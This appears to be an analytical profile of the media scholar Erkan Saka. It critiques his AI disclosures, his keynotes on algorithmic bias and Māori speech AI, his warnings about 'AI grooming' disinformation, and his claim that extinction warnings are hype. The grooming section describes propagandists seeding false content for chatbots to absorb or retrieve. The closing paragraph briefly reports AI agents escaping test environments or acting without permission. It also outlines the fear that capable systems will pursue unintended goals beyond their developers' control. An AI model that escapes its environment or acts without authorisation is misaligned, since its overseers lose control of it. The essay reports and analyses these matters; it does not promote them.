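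Saka took much of the reading list from the handbook that contains his own chapter. In the third week students read a chapter on "prompt ethnography". *Prompt Ethnography* (Udupa, 2026) presents this method as a way to investigate why AI models answer politically charged questions as they do. The researcher questions a model, reflects on the exchange, and compares it with public controversies about how such models behave. The method is inexpensive and easy to teach. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and its developers can change it without notice, so students need to repeat their questions and record the date and the model.

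In the fourth week, students read short articles about anthropological authorship and generative AI, including one on how scholars should disclose their use of it. Saka asked them to come to class with an opinion on what the course's own AI policy should be.

Saka's planned book on data politics in the "global majority", roughly the countries outside the West, grew out of doctoral seminars he taught, and he linked it to his ethnography of Turkish language models. He has also taught outside the university. He began in Istanbul newsrooms, and in 2026 he held workshops for journalists in Adana, in southern Turkey, and in Yüksekova, near the Iranian border.

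### AI tools on the blog

Saka uses AI in his own writing and says so in several blog posts. On 29 December 2025 he published *A Personal Recap of 2025*, which he had compiled from blog posts, calendar entries and saved links "using only AI tools" (ChatGPT and Claude). It refers to him in the third person, as "Erkan". When he posted the Özyeğin talk in February 2026, he said Claude had helped him turn it into an essay "with proper citations". He marked the text of a keynote speech of 9 May 2026 as "Formatted by using Claude.ai". For a post about the anthropologist Michael M. J. Fischer, who had been on his thesis committee, he asked the AI search engine Perplexity for an introduction and told readers his personal notes would come separately.

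This is more than many academics disclose, and more than Saka did in 2008, when he didn't tell readers that most of a seminar paper came from an earlier text. Readers can learn from the labels which tool he used and roughly what for, but not how carefully he checked the result or how much of the wording or argument is his. "Formatted", for example, could mean that Claude added some headings or that it rewrote every paragraph.

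The citations in the Özyeğin essay suggest that Saka didn't check it closely enough. The essay credits "The Age of Algorithmic Anxiety", a *New Yorker* article, to Alexis Madrigal and dates it to 2014, but Kyle Chayka wrote it in 2022. The essay also cites a 2015 article called "Transparency in search of a theory" for a passage on how the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media governs its language data, a subject that article is unlikely to cover. Either Saka or Claude may have supplied these references, but Saka is responsible for what he publishes under his name, and a student who relied on the reference list could repeat the mistakes.

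In "The Knowledge Not Yet Written", an episode of his blog series on academic life, Saka wrote that generative systems are extraordinarily good at summarising and organising published scholarship, "mostly properly". He thought this made ethnography more important than ever, since fieldwork produces knowledge that nobody has written down yet. The Özyeğin essay tends to support his point. He described the talk as "livelier and anecdotal", but the published version is mostly a survey of other people's work, with hardly anything from his own fieldwork. If he posted his speaking notes beside essays like this one, readers could see what he had said and what Claude had added or left out.

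## His public arguments about AI

### No neutral machine

In *There Is No Neutral Machine* (2026), a keynote speech at a Bilgi conference on 9 May, Saka opened by arguing that democracy requires citizens to understand what shapes their lives and to be able to challenge and change it. AI is now one of the things that shape them, because algorithms rank job candidates, set prices and moderate speech. Who designs these systems, and whose values they build in, is therefore a political question. On this view, a company that calls its system neutral is making a political claim, and the public is entitled to examine it.

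The speech gives two reasons for denying that algorithms are neutral, and they don't fit together well. One is that programmers always build their own values and assumptions into an algorithm. The other is that algorithms are "empty shells" that gain power only when people use them, so their consequences depend entirely on the setting. If algorithms really were empty, their designers' values would hardly matter. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that designers limit what a system can do and its users determine much of the rest.

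One of his best examples is a study of American health care that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. An algorithm identified patients who needed extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because Black patients had historically received less care, they had cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were without anyone having to intend it.

Saka added that a technical audit of the model would have found nothing wrong. This goes too far, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with a statistical audit that compared the health of Black and White patients with the same risk score. Saka also cited the 2018 Gender Shades study, in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates of about 34 per cent for darker-skinned women in commercial face-analysis software. Somebody who knows the society has to suggest which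 groups to compare, but the comparison itself is ordinary measurement. If no system is neutral, the useful questions are how biased each one is and in whose favour, and answering them also takes measurement.

### The Māori speech recogniser

Saka wanted to show that the social sciences and humanities can help build AI as well as criticise it. His most detailed example was Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand. In 2013 the community's elders decided to put its recordings online. The big commercial platforms would have required the station to sign over some of its rights, so it built its own platform. It then wanted software to transcribe spoken Māori, and more than 2,500 people contributed over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The licence allows the speech to be used only for the benefit of the Māori people.

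Saka said Te Hiku's software was 92 per cent accurate and compared this with a "word error rate of 73%" for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. These figures can't be compared directly because one measures accuracy and the other measures errors. Word error rate is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Accuracy usually means 100 per cent minus that rate. If Saka used the term that way, Te Hiku's error rate was 8 per cent, which is 65 percentage points lower than Whisper's, although a listener comparing 92 with 73 would think the gap was only 19.

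The 92 per cent figure appears in Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article on the website of the chip maker NVIDIA, whose hardware and software Te Hiku uses. Lee gave no figure for Whisper. Saka gave one without a source, and it may come from Te Hiku's own tests. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, compared the station's models with several versions of Whisper on the same recordings and reported that Te Hiku's error rate had fallen from 27 to 10 per cent.

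Whisper does much better on some other recordings. ElevenLabs, which sells a competing product, reports that Whisper has a word error rate of 36.5 per cent for Māori on FLEURS, a public test set covering about a hundred languages. Te Hiku's model got worse on FLEURS as it got better at recognising native speakers' speech.

Duncan and colleagues had good reasons to distrust FLEURS. Its Māori sentences are translations of Wikipedia text, and some have a beginner's grammar. Only four people seem to read them aloud, two with poor pronunciation. Te Hiku made its own test with 37 speakers, including a section for native speakers born before 1930. It keeps the test private to protect the community's control over its language, so outsiders can't check the comparison with Whisper. Duncan and colleagues acknowledged that their test favours the Māori of the far north.

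All this supports Saka's thesis better than the 92 per cent figure does. Neither test is neutral, and an engineer who chooses between them partly decides whose Māori the software will understand.

Saka attributed the model's success to the station's relationship with its community. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes an episode that supports his view. A new version of the model had a lower error rate but had begun to make mistakes with a regional accent in which people pronounce "wh" as "h". It turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The station delayed the release until its engineers fixed the problem, partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings from around the country.

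But Te Hiku had also moved to a newer type of neural network and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000, some of it in English. Whisper learned from 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Some of Te Hiku's advantage may come from having more data.

The advantage in accuracy may not last, either. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato paper, describes some AI models as already highly proficient in Māori and treats this as a loss of Māori control over the language. An argument for community-built AI based on accuracy would weaken once the large companies caught up. The argument based on control would still hold, though Te Hiku trains its models on eight NVIDIA processors, the kind of dependence that Saka criticised in Turkey's national language model two months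 later.

### Tacit knowledge

Saka's boldest claim in the keynote was that tacit knowledge is a boundary generative AI can't cross, "not as a current limitation but by design". The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term for what people know but can't fully put into words. Saka's examples were a surgeon's judgement, a diplomat's instinct and a teacher's reading of a classroom.

This gets the design almost backwards. Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle for older programs because a programmer had to write down the rules. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to be able to state the rules. Te Hiku's recogniser had learned from recordings to transcribe "hakarongo" as *whakarongo*, "to listen", much as a local listener would. By late 2026, AI agents could also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Such jobs involve many small judgements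 about what to try next, most of which programmers would struggle to explain.

Saka could reply that these skills are, in his words, "constituted through social practice", so a machine outside that practice doesn't have them, however well it performs. A surgeon's judgement would then include having trained under other surgeons and answering to them for mistakes. That is a reasonable way to use the word "knowledge", but it no longer predicts anything AI will be unable to do.

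Teachers are a harder case for AI, because much of what a teacher notices in a classroom never reaches a chatbot. But this is a limit on the information the system receives, and cameras and microphones could supply some of what is missing.

### AI answers and shared reality

Saka took up a different worry on 14 November 2026, in a TEDx talk in Samsun, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. He had already given a keynote on AI and truth that April, *Whose Truth Gets Optimized?* (2026). In his notes on the Samsun talk, *Who Writes the Truth?* (2026), he recalled that when he started blogging in 2004, a search returned ten links and the reader could see who was speaking. Now it often returns one fluent paragraph with its sources in small print. English dominates the text that AI models learn from, so someone in Samsun who asks about the city may get an outsider's account of it. Newspaper readers all saw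 the same page, but each chatbot user gets a separate answer, and Saka fears that people will lose the common ground on which they argue.

His evidence that people no longer look behind the answer comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In 2025 it found that people clicked through to another site on 8 per cent of visits when an AI summary appeared above the search results, and on 15 per cent when there was none. Only 1 per cent clicked a source inside the summary. The summaries may well have caused much of the difference, but they don't appear at random, and if the search engine shows them mostly for simple questions, people might have clicked less on those searches anyway. Even without a summary, people clicked through on only about one visit in seven, so most weren't checking sources before AI summaries.

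Saka's own research also casts doubt on the idea that newspapers give the public a common account of events. The Turkish newspapers in his Gulf crisis study didn't even agree on how to spell the Syrian president's name. A chatbot that gave supporters of every party roughly the same answer might leave them with more in common. Researchers could test whether chatbots do this by running an algorithm audit with many different people's accounts, but Saka offered no such evidence in his notes.

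### AI grooming

Saka's work on trolls had already dealt with false stories planted for other people to repeat. In Samsun he described a version aimed at AI models, which he calls AI grooming. A propagandist publishes false content so that the models will learn it and pass it on to their users. His example was "Pravda", a Moscow-based network of websites that publishes in dozens of languages but has few human readers.

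The idea and most of the name are older than the talk. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned of "LLM grooming" by the same network in February 2025, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot.)

Saka relied on a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In early 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. About a third of the answers repeated the false story, and seven chatbots cited articles from the network. In July, an Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* (2025), called the evidence thin. According to Briefly's summary of the piece, NewsGuard hadn't released its prompts and had counted cautious answers as failures.

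Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower figure from a separate test. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers thought that such references could come from "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot can find little reliable material.

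The study was small and used different prompts from NewsGuard's, so its 5 per cent figure doesn't refute NewsGuard's 33 per cent. Data voids don't rule out grooming either. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research that found hostile states may be targeting these voids. But the study makes it doubtful that chatbots repeat such stories as often as NewsGuard's result suggests. Saka didn't mention the dispute in his notes.

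He also conflated two ways a false story can reach a chatbot's answer. The model may absorb it during training, or the chatbot may find it by searching the web when someone asks a question. Saka described the first, and concluded that fact-checking comes too late because the lie is already in the model. But when a chatbot cites an article, it has probably just looked the article up. In that case the company can block the site, and a fact-checker can publish a correction for the chatbot to find. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories NewsGuard had used, and provided links to fact-checkers.

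Saka proposed three remedies. He said people should ask who wrote an answer and click on its sources. They should also write more themselves, by recording local knowledge, contributing to Turkish Wikipedia and digitising their cities' archives. Finally, they should demand to know what data companies train their models on and who oversees them.

Clicking on sources works well against a bad article that the chatbot has just found, but much less well against a lie learned in training, which may have no source to click on. Writing more in Turkish is the best of the three, especially if data voids are the main problem, because it fills them. Saka again gave Te Hiku as a model and asked, "Why not Samsun?" But Te Hiku refuses outsiders access to its data, whereas anyone can copy Wikipedia, including the companies whose power worries him. People in Samsun would have to decide whether they mainly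 want AI to describe their city correctly or to control what it learns.

### Extinction warnings as hype

Saka's *For AI leaders Doom is a form of hype!* (2026), written on 10 September, begins, "I am so fed up with doomy statements from the AI leaders." The BBC had reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) at the AI company Anthropic, saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. The occasion was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

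After this opening, Saka told readers that the rest was a report "curated by Perplexity", the AI search engine. Parts of it are in the first person, in the voice of "a media scholar", so it is hard to tell which sentences he wrote. It is fair to treat the thesis as his because he published the report under a title that states it, but Perplexity may have chosen the evidence.

Hubinger and Coxon may mean every word, but a media scholar wants to know who gets to make such warnings, what effect they have, and how investors, regulators and the public respond. One answer is that warning that AI could kill everyone also advertises how powerful it is. Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and spreads them while condemning it.

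The post supports this with cases in which companies warned of danger and carried on. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to license powerful models, then said within days that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same week the company released what it called its most powerful product yet.

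Such behaviour looks hypocritical, but fear of competitors would also explain it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the heads of these companies are frightened of what they are building and would like somebody to stop the race, though most don't believe that anyone can. He conceded in the testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, that they may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he called the idea that worry about extinction is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the worry goes back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, wrote in 1965 about whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. So the companies didn't invent the idea, although they could still be exploiting it.

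Many people in the industry also play down the danger. According to the post itself, leaders from Meta didn't sign a 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, mocked such "prophecies of doom". Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation, while OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back a $125 million network on the other side. If extinction warnings reliably helped AI companies, their leaders would presumably agree more about giving them.

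The argument's main weakness is that a warning can be useful to the person who gives it and still be true. A vaccine maker profits from warnings about a pandemic, but its profits don't show whether a pandemic is coming. The post appears to avoid this problem by asking only about effects, but it also complains that extinction warnings "crowd out almost everything else". That complaint is serious only if the danger deserves less attention than it gets, and if Hubinger's 10 per cent were about right, the danger would deserve a great deal. Richard Seymour made a similar case six days later in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but unlike the post, his article takes a position on the danger by presenting extinction as a fantasy.

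Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran survey experiments to test whether the warnings crowd out other concerns, and published the results in 2025. People who read about extinction risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms that AI is already causing.

The post also discusses several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments or acted without permission. It treats these as failures of engineering and governance, not the work of a malevolent machine. That description is sensible, but it doesn't count against the people who fear extinction, because most of them don't expect a malevolent machine either. They expect a very capable system to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, and they fear that by then the developers won't be able to stop it.
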